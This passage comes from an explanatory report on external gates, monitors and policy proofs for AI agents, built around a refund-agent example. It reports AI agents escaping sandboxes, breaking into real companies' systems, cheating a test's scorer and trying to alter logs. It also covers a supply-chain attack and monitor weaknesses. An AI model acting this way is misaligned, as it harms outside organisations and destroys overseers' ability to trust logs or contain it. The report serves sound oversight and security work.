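| Keep credentials safe | A malicious update copies the payment credentials and sends them to a thief |
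| See only the data it needs | A change of settings sends customers' private messages to the gate |
| Apply the policy the shop intended | Someone types a limit of $10,000 instead of $100 |
| Cover every route to the money | An agent that nobody registered pays refunds from another account |
| Keep honest records | Someone with access to the log deletes a payment from it |

Sharing too much customer data with the gate is an easy mistake to miss. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing every action the policy doesn't permit does not prevent it. The shop's gate needs the amount to judge a refund. If an engineer also makes the customer's message available to the policy, the gate refuses nothing new, so no error or complaint reveals the change. When Oswal and Cadeddu's own gate meets a kind of action that nobody has defined, it records only the names of the action's details, in a table that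 has no column for their values.

Covering every agent is difficult because a gate controls only the agents that call it. In an afternoon, an employee can set up a second refund agent that never calls the gate. Oswal and Cadeddu have written software to search a company's code for unknown agents, but their running system doesn't use it yet.

### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between applications and language models. It decides which applications may use which models and holds the credentials for using them. An attacker who takes it over gains much the same control as one who takes over the shop's gate, although LiteLLM doesn't judge refunds.

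On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index programmers install Python software from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a server not affiliated with the company.

The attackers got in through a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran a scanner called Trivy that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read passwords it didn't need.

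LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is easier to believe because, by its estimate, programmers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would make only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes. Not every download led to a theft, but the recruiting company Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

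Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were unaffected by the two malicious versions because that package specifies an exact version of every dependency. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. It recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any release less than, for example, three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions, but it also delays fixes unless the operator makes an exception for them.

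*Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway checks a caller's key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), someone without a key could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, gaining access to the credentials the gateway manages. LiteLLM fixed the flaw before announcing it, but many operators had evidently not updated. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers were exploiting it within days.

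After the March attack, LiteLLM had audited its earlier releases and listed them as clean. At least seven of those releases contained the flaw, as did the new version LiteLLM published on 30 March. The audit checked each release for signs of the attackers' code and for differences from its source, so it could not find a mistake in the source itself. Dholakia and Jaff had also written, while outside security researchers were helping them, that their investigation so far ruled out attacks by anyone without a login.

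Traefik Labs' *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) uses the March attack to argue for keeping an agent's controls outside the program that runs it. Traefik sells gateways of this kind. Its argument about the agent is sound, but LiteLLM is also a gateway, and an operator that gathers its credentials in one gateway creates a more valuable target. Traefik also advises using several independent layers, which would have helped here. A network rule that let the gateway contact only known model suppliers could have stopped it from sending the stolen passwords to an unfamiliar server.

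### Test environments that were open to the internet

Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems by giving them practice targets on an isolated network. The isolation is the gate, because it should keep the agent's actions from reaching real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the isolation was missing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the secret it had to find, so both the coverage and the policy were faulty. The earliest incident dated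 from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything either.

The three models involved showed different degrees of restraint:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company's systems in four runs. Each time it eventually recognised that the company was real, and each time it continued. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data.
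- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that the internet it saw was simulated. It took the date, 2026, as part of the proof.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

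The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). That is a fair description of a model that believed what Anthropic had told it, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 took the real systems to be part of the challenge, but its account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

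Like Anthropic, Meta said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic began its review because of a more serious case at OpenAI, where agents got past isolation that was in place. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, its models overcame the controls that kept them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine.

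OpenAI had placed each agent in a separate sandbox meant to confine it, but about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised shared channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, sometimes by trying to alter logs. If an agent can write to the log, an operator can't rely on it as evidence of what the agent did.

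At least one agent judged another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part, according to reasoning quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The other agents carried on, so its refusal protected nobody.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The company also acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Because these agents were unusually good at attacking computers, the incident is strong evidence against relying on isolation alone for an agent whose task is to break into systems,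 but weak evidence about a refund agent with four fixed tools.

Both developers had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do, as AISI did in its own exercise that July. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says only that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The developers made both judgements themselves, after the events. Even if they are right, safeguards protect people only while those who control them keep them switched on.

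### Who checks the checker?

An operator can respond to each of these failures by adding another check, but the new check might fail too, so it needs a check of its own. An additional check can even create the opening for an attack, as happened with LiteLLM's scanner.

The usual answer is that a chain of checks can end in something simple enough for people to examine completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. An engineer with enough time can read a gate's few thousand lines of code, and a manager can read a ten-line policy in a minute. The shop still has to trust something at each step, but that thing is smaller, changes less often and is easier to inspect.

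Oswal and Cadeddu put part of this answer into practice by making their gate govern their own company's agents, which process records of decisions and deliver evidence to customers' security systems. These agents need the same permissions as a customer's agents, and the same switch can stop them. They have their own action types, so a customer's policy can't authorise them by accident. The gate enforces this separation by checking which agent is connecting, rather than relying on the names of the actions.

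This removes a common weakness, in which a supplier's own software has special access that no gate controls, but it doesn't show that the gate works. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that a flawed mechanism is still flawed when its makers apply it to themselves. The verifier that checked nothing for fifty days was part of this system, and they found two similar faults: alerts that nothing was monitoring, and a readiness check that could never report a problem. A status display that turned green only after the verifier had checked a recent record would soon reveal a disconnected verifier.

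### Proving what a policy allows

People can misread even a short policy, especially when several rules interact. Oswal and Cadeddu's gate uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon whose policies can be checked by mathematical proof. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues introduced it in *Cedar* (2024).

A Cedar policy is a set of rules that either permit or forbid an action. The language combines them as follows:

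allowed = (at least one "permit" rule matches) and (no "forbid" rule matches)

Cedar refuses an action if no rule matches it, or if any "forbid" rule does, even when other rules permit the action. Cedar's developers wrote a precise model of the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the model has these properties.

The second kind of proof concerns a particular policy. Suppose one of the shop's rules permits refunds of up to $100, and another permits any refund a manager has confirmed. During a product recall, an engineer adds a third rule that permits refunds on recalled products. To check whether the policy would ever allow a refund above $100 without confirmation, software translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for such a refund. Here it finds one, a $250 refund for a recalled coffee machine. Ordinary tests would find this only if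 someone thought to try a recalled product.

The shop could fix the problem by adding a rule that forbids any refund above $100 without confirmation. The search would then find no counterexample. That result covers every possible amount and order, and no "permit" rule that someone adds later can undo it.

Such a proof is possible because Cedar leaves out features, like open-ended loops, that would make its policies too hard to analyse. The proof depends on facts that it doesn't check. If the gate wrongly records that a manager has confirmed a refund, the policy will work as written and still allow a payment that the shop never approved. The proof also doesn't show that every payment reaches the gate, or that $100 was the right limit. The software that makes decisions in practice is separate from the model in Lean. Cedar's developers compare the two on large numbers of randomly generated cases,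 which tests the software thoroughly but doesn't prove that it always matches the model.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier

A customer may also need to know what the gate did. If the supplier runs the gate, the supplier's own account of whether the gate stopped a certain payment is weak evidence in a dispute. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore let customers export the signed, linked records of the gate's decisions and check them with a separate program on a computer the supplier doesn't control.

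If someone deletes the record of a $250 refund from the middle of the log, the check fails because the next record contains a hash of the missing one. But an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite all the later records and sign them again, and the new log would pass the check. Only a customer who had kept an earlier export could see that the history had changed. The shop should therefore export the records regularly instead of waiting for a dispute.

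A set of records may also be incomplete even if every record in it is valid, for example because the supplier left out the last hour. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export must state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and must be labelled incomplete when the system can't tell. Their own system once got this wrong.

Signed records show what the gate's operator wrote down, but not which program made the decision. Hardware can provide evidence about that. A design called Proof-of-Guardrail uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to alter. In general, this kind of proof works in four steps:

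1. The operator publishes the guardrail's code, and anyone can compute its hash.
2. The operator loads the code into the protected area, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement containing that hash, using a key built into the hardware.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code.

If they match, the customer has good evidence that the published guardrail ran, without having to trust the operator's word. The customer still has to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have found ways to attack such protected areas before. The proof also covers only whether the published code ran, so a lenient guard model can run exactly as published and still approve a fraudulent refund. An operator could use the proof to make a weak guardrail look reassuring. The proof also doesn't show that the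 agent has no way to act without going through the guardrail.

### Whether a developer's own gate is external

Suppose the shop rents its model from a developer that also offers a gate. The gate is external in all three senses set out at the start, since it is outside the model, the agent's process and the shop's organisation. But the same company supplies both the agent and the check on it, and can change either.

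Khaled Sawaf, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (2026) that AI developers are not governing at all when they set their own safety thresholds, run their own evaluations and decide whether to release their own models. He compares governing with refereeing, auditing and licensing. A football team that makes the calls in its own match, for example, isn't refereeing, even badly.

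He then applies what he calls the cross-spectrum test. He arranges threats on a scale that runs from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take serious actions nobody approved. An arrangement passes only if it holds at every point, and success at one point earns no credit elsewhere. Sawaf finds that every current approach fails for the same reason, which is that it depends on the developer's cooperation:

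- Safety training, filters and scaling policies are the developer's own work, and the developer can change or remove them.
- Laws such as the European Union's AI Act reach a model mainly through what its developer reports.
- Schemes that offer companies a choice of regulatory burdens, in return for honest disclosure, work only if the company accepts one of the choices and knows what its own system is doing.

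Sawaf's most useful argument concerns a hypothetical developer whose internal checks never make a mistake. Outsiders still couldn't know this, because their only evidence would come from the developer. He distinguishes capability, which is what a check can do, from legitimacy, which requires that others can verify what it did. The LiteLLM audit illustrates the difference, since customers could confirm the company's assurances only by examining the software themselves.

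He proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users, run by someone who doesn't answer to the developer. It would check every request and response against rules set by governments before either took effect. Outsiders could inspect its decisions. He presents no test of this design and leaves the technical details to a later paper.

Sawaf's argument from the meaning of "governance" proves less than he suggests. Even if internal safeguards don't count as governance, they may still prevent most of the harm, which gives an operator more reason to care about them than about the word. His pass-or-fail test is also so demanding that his own design may not pass it. The agents that reached Hugging Face did their damage through computer networks, not through messages to a user, so a layer that watched only the user's side would have missed it. Someone also has to connect the layer to the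 developer's system, and unless a law compels the developer to allow this, the layer too depends on the developer's cooperation.

Sawaf's examples from other fields point towards the same conclusion. He cites financial auditors, bank supervisors and the United States Food and Drug Administration. A drug company can't approve its own product, but it usually pays for and organises the trials that the agency examines. Companies likewise choose and pay their auditors. These arrangements still rely on the governed party for information, and they work as well as they do because withholding or falsifying it has legal consequences.

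### Letting outsiders in

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer sets the terms of their access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report says otherwise. In comments on the report, readers object that OpenAI demanded very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They call for access like that of the agency that investigates American plane crashes, by law if necessary.

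A thorough investigation of the kind METR describes would take more than six days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how this changed the model.

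In September 2026, the two developers promised outsiders a more lasting role. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

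Evaluators inside a company would address Sawaf's complaint that outsiders see only results. But they would still depend on the company's cooperation, because the company can withdraw a voluntary promise or limit what they see. Evaluators who rely on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, also have a reason to avoid offending it. This creates a risk of capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. Publishing the terms of access, and having someone other than the company pay the evaluators, would reduce that risk.

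Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR's list includes complete records and training data, and anyone who holds such material becomes a target for thieves, as LiteLLM's scanner did. Evaluators would need narrow permissions that expire quickly, which makes a broad investigation harder.

The work involved also limits who can use independent checks. Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent connected to their gate needed several times as much code as the same agent without it. Each agent also needed an extra program running beside it to manage its identity, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. Most of the code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes far less work to connect than the first. A shop with only one refund agent has no other agents to reuse the code for, and may do better with a limit that its payment company already enforces.

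## Dividing the work between the agent and the gate

Customers can persuade an agent that polices itself to break its rules, and a software update can change its behavior without warning. A gate resists persuasion, but it can't read a complaint or work out what a customer needs. Most recent proposals therefore use both and divide the work in much the same way.

### The agent proposes and the gate decides

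In the robot system that Qin and colleagues designed, the agent interprets the task, makes a plan and chooses which of its abilities to use. A separate layer determines whether, when and how each action may go ahead. One reason for the split is that the operator should be able to tighten the limits without rewriting the agent, because an action that is harmless in a simulation may be dangerous beside a person.

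At the shop, the agent would read the complaint, look up the order, judge whether the story is plausible and propose a refund. The gate would compare the amount with $100 and look for a manager's confirmation. The agent can be stricter than the gate by turning down a $60 refund that the gate would allow, but it can't pay a $250 refund that the gate holds.

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that better models would still need the gate. They describe alignment as a property of the model and authority as a property of the deployment. Even a perfectly well-intentioned refund agent has too much authority if its password also opens the payroll account.

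The gate may keep working after an action begins. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer that Qin and colleagues built stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, and rival methods that checked in advance did about as well. But when conditions changed partway through an action, robots without the layer carried on unsafely every time, while robots with it did so 22.2% of the time. The rival methods detected none of these later violations because they had no continuous monitoring. The result supports monitoring actions as they run, but it doesn't show that this design works better than another design with continuous monitoring would. In the shop, the equivalent is a gate that can stop a batch of refunds halfway through.

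### Two checkpoints that must not learn

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory published in September 2026, Ferreira gives this division a more formal basis. Ferreira argues that an agent should monitor itself for warning signs such as low confidence, failing tools, conflicting memories or unusual requests for authority, and then ask for help, do less, wait or stop. For example, if the order database began returning blank records, the refund agent could stop proposing refunds, while a gate that checks only refund amounts would not detect the problem.

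Ferreira calls this internal regulation "necessary but insufficient". An agent that is compromised, misconfigured or drifting can't be the only authority over its own limits. The theory therefore requires two enforcement points outside anything that learns:

- The consent gate controls what the agent may perceive. At the shop, it would withhold the records of every customer except the one in the conversation.
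- The action firewall controls which of the agent's chosen actions take effect. It would hold the $250 refund.

Training and feedback must not be able to change either one. An identifiable owner must also be able to shut the agent down from outside. Most gates in published tests resemble the action firewall, but the consent gate adds useful protection because an agent can't leak a record it never received.

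The theory comes with no experiments, and its two claims are not equally well supported. Some agents have lost their rules or reasoned their way around them, which is good evidence that internal regulation is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the goal. A gate that sent every unusual action to a person could keep the shop's money safe without the agent's help, but the agent would then save the staff little work. Internal regulation is therefore needed mainly to make the agent and the gate useful together.

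Ferreira also notes that when an agent judges what is urgent, someone can exaggerate a danger to make it act sooner than it should. A customer might claim, for example, that the coffee machine had started a fire. A fixed limit on payments would still apply.

A strict reading of the requirement rules out a guard model as the final authority, because a guard model is itself a learned system. An operator could still use one as an extra check before the fixed rules.

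### When checks inside the agent's process are enough

Some agents don't need a separate gate. Oswal and Cadeddu set three conditions for relying on built-in checks, and each removes a reason for having a gate. If the agent's actions are few and fixed, a programmer can write a check for each. If it deals with no outside parties, fewer people can try to manipulate it. If no outsider will need proof of what it did, the operator's own logs are enough.

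An agent that sorts the shop's product photographs into folders meets all three conditions. The refund agent meets only the first, because its customers are outside parties and an auditor or the payment company may want proof of what it paid.

This concession is more credible because it goes against Oswal and Cadeddu's commercial interest, but the conditions omit the size of the possible loss. A warehouse agent with two tools could meet all three conditions even if one tool deleted the stock database. The agent must also be unable to change or skip the code that checks it, as Erlingsson and Schneider required of monitors placed inside a program.

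### Five actions of the refund agent

An operator can divide the work separately for each kind of action, since one agent may do both trivial and dangerous things. Five considerations matter most. If the operator can easily reverse an action, it can check the result afterwards. A large possible loss justifies a slower check. Open-ended actions, such as writing free text or code, are harder to cover with rules. A person can take part only if there is enough time. If an outsider needs evidence, the record should come from something other than the agent.

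The last action in the table is one the shop might add during a product recall. The agent would write a script to refund 400 buyers of a $250 machine.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible loss | Set of possible actions | Time available | Who needs evidence? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Small, if limited to this customer | Fixed | Seconds | The shop | The agent decides, and code in its process limits the search |
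| Email the customer | No | Usually small | Open | Minutes | The customer, in a dispute | The agent writes, and a gate fixes the recipient and keeps a copy |
| Refund $90 | Rarely | $90, but more if repeated | Fixed | Seconds | The shop's auditor | The agent decides within a gate's limit and daily cap |
| Refund $250 | Rarely | $250 | Fixed | Hours | The shop's auditor | The agent proposes, a gate holds and a manager approves |
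| Run a script that refunds 400 buyers | Rarely | $100,000 | Open | Days | The auditor and the payment company | The agent drafts, staff check the list and a gate pays only what is on it |

The script needs the most separation. Because a reviewer may overlook a mistake in the code, staff should approve the list of payments it produces. The script should run without the payment credentials, and the gate should pay only the listed amounts to the listed customers, so the shop doesn't have to trust the code.

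The email remains the weakest point. The gate can make sure it goes to the right customer, but the agent might still promise a refund the shop never intended. A guard model could look for such promises, or staff could read a sample of the emails.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps with the less obvious cases. A gate pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *c* + *b* × *B*.

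The left side is the loss the gate prevents per action, where *p* is the share of the agent's actions that violate the policy, *m* is the share of those violations the gate misses, and *L* is the loss from one violation. The right side is the gate's cost per action, where *c* is the cost of a check, *b* is the over-blocking rate, and *B* is the cost of wrongly refusing an action.

Suppose the agent breaks the policy in 0.1% of refunds and the gate misses 10% of those violations. Each check costs $0.001. The gate also wrongly refuses 0.5% of refunds, and each wrong refusal costs $2. Over 10,000 refunds, the agent commits ten violations and the gate stops nine. The checks cost $10 and the fifty wrong refusals cost $100.

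| Loss per violation | Loss prevented per 10,000 refunds | Cost of the gate | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $3,600 | $110 | Yes |
| $5 | $45 | $110 | No |

The gate breaks even when a violation costs about $12. Wrong refusals account for ten-elevenths of the gate's cost, so the shop would gain more from reducing them than from making the gate cheaper to run. If the over-blocking rate were 7.5%, as it was for the trained guard in PolicyGym, the break-even loss would rise to about $168. Missed violations affect the break-even point less, since a gate that missed half of them would still break even at $22.

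The rule treats *p* as fixed, although removing a gate may raise it. If violations rose to 5% because dishonest customers learned that nobody checked $5 refunds, the gate would prevent $2,250 of losses per 10,000 refunds, about twenty times its cost. The same customers would also look for violations that the gate misses, so *m* would rise too.

An average loss can also hide a rare disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million adds only $5 to the average cost per action, but the shop might not survive such a loss. The danger grows when many agents share a model and fail together.

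The rule leaves out the cost of building the gate, the delay it adds and the disruption when it fails. If connecting the agent cost $5,000, the shop would need about 14,300 refunds at the $400 level to recover that. The rule also leaves out the value of evidence in a dispute and any harm to other people, such as a customer endangered by a leaked address, which may cost the shop nothing.

### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

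Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one of the best-documented commercial examples of combining an agent's own judgment with an external gate. The agent originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a classifier took over most of those approvals. The company's main concern was an overeager agent. In past incidents, the agent had deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction and had tried to alter a live database.

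An action can take one of three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, along with actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
2. File edits inside the project also go ahead, because version control lets the user review and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

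The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools return. Removing the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something, and removing the results keeps out most text that an attacker might have planted. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

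The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the identifier or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the explanations and results did worse on overeager actions. One that received only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

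The refund agent couldn't use this design unchanged. A programmer who uses Claude Code usually has authority over the project, so the classifier can treat the programmer's messages as permission. Customers write to the refund agent, and an attack would begin in their messages, so the shop's classifier would need to look for permission in the manager's system instead.

Each decision has up to two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier evaluates the action again, with longer reasoning.

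| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. The 17% figure is uncertain, because with a sample of 52 the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

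With a 0.4% false alarm rate, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. A blocked agent therefore receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over, which also limits how many times a manipulated agent can try again.

Harder tests give less reassuring results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied factors such as risk and how much an action could affect. Auto mode missed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Among the 160 actions routed to the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The classifier doesn't check the routes the other actions took, which partly explains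 the higher overall rate.

The experiment's instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. But they suggest that the classifier is weakest when the user's limits are unclear, which is also when the agent is most likely to misjudge them.

By Ferreira's standard, the classifier can't be the final enforcement point because it is a learned system. But fixed permission rules apply before it, and an operator can use them for actions that should never depend on a model's judgement.

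### People who approve by habit

A person could review requests instead of a classifier, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to single commands.

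Anthropic tested this directly by paying 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. (Approving the request did nothing harmful.)

Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made reviewers worse, but showing them fewer requests would not be enough by itself, because even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands.

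Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Participants stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. But participants had no project of their own to protect, and a manager reviewing a $250 refund has a much simpler decision than someone reviewing a system command. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

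Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

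Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, supplied artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen auto mode's classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

In another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The same evaluation gives clearer evidence that automatic review can help. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

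Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans a week later. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned these comparisons, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence supports replacing habitual approval of routine commands. The few decisions left to people need to be presented in a way they will read.

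### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to publish advice on the same division. Singapore launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework is non-binding guidance that recommends both technical and non-technical measures.

Singapore's framework starts with assessing and limiting risks, which in practice means deciding what an agent may access before deciding how far to trust it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework was updated on 20 May. The new version adds case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Approval fatigue is closely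 related to automation bias, because a reviewer who has seen an agent make fifty sensible requests expects the next one to be sensible too.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took a more cautious position in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), the American agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. It is the five countries' first guidance specifically on agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

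According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, operators should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They should also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

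This advice favours external limits, because an operator can't contain an agent by relying on the agent's own restraint. For the shop, it would support small refunds under a daily cap and weigh against the recall script. The advice is harder to apply to an agent that must read customers' records to do its job. Restricting each search to one customer would at least avoid broad access.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A person who clicks "approve" on nearly every request would formally meet this requirement but provide little effective oversight.

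The duty applies only to certain uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).
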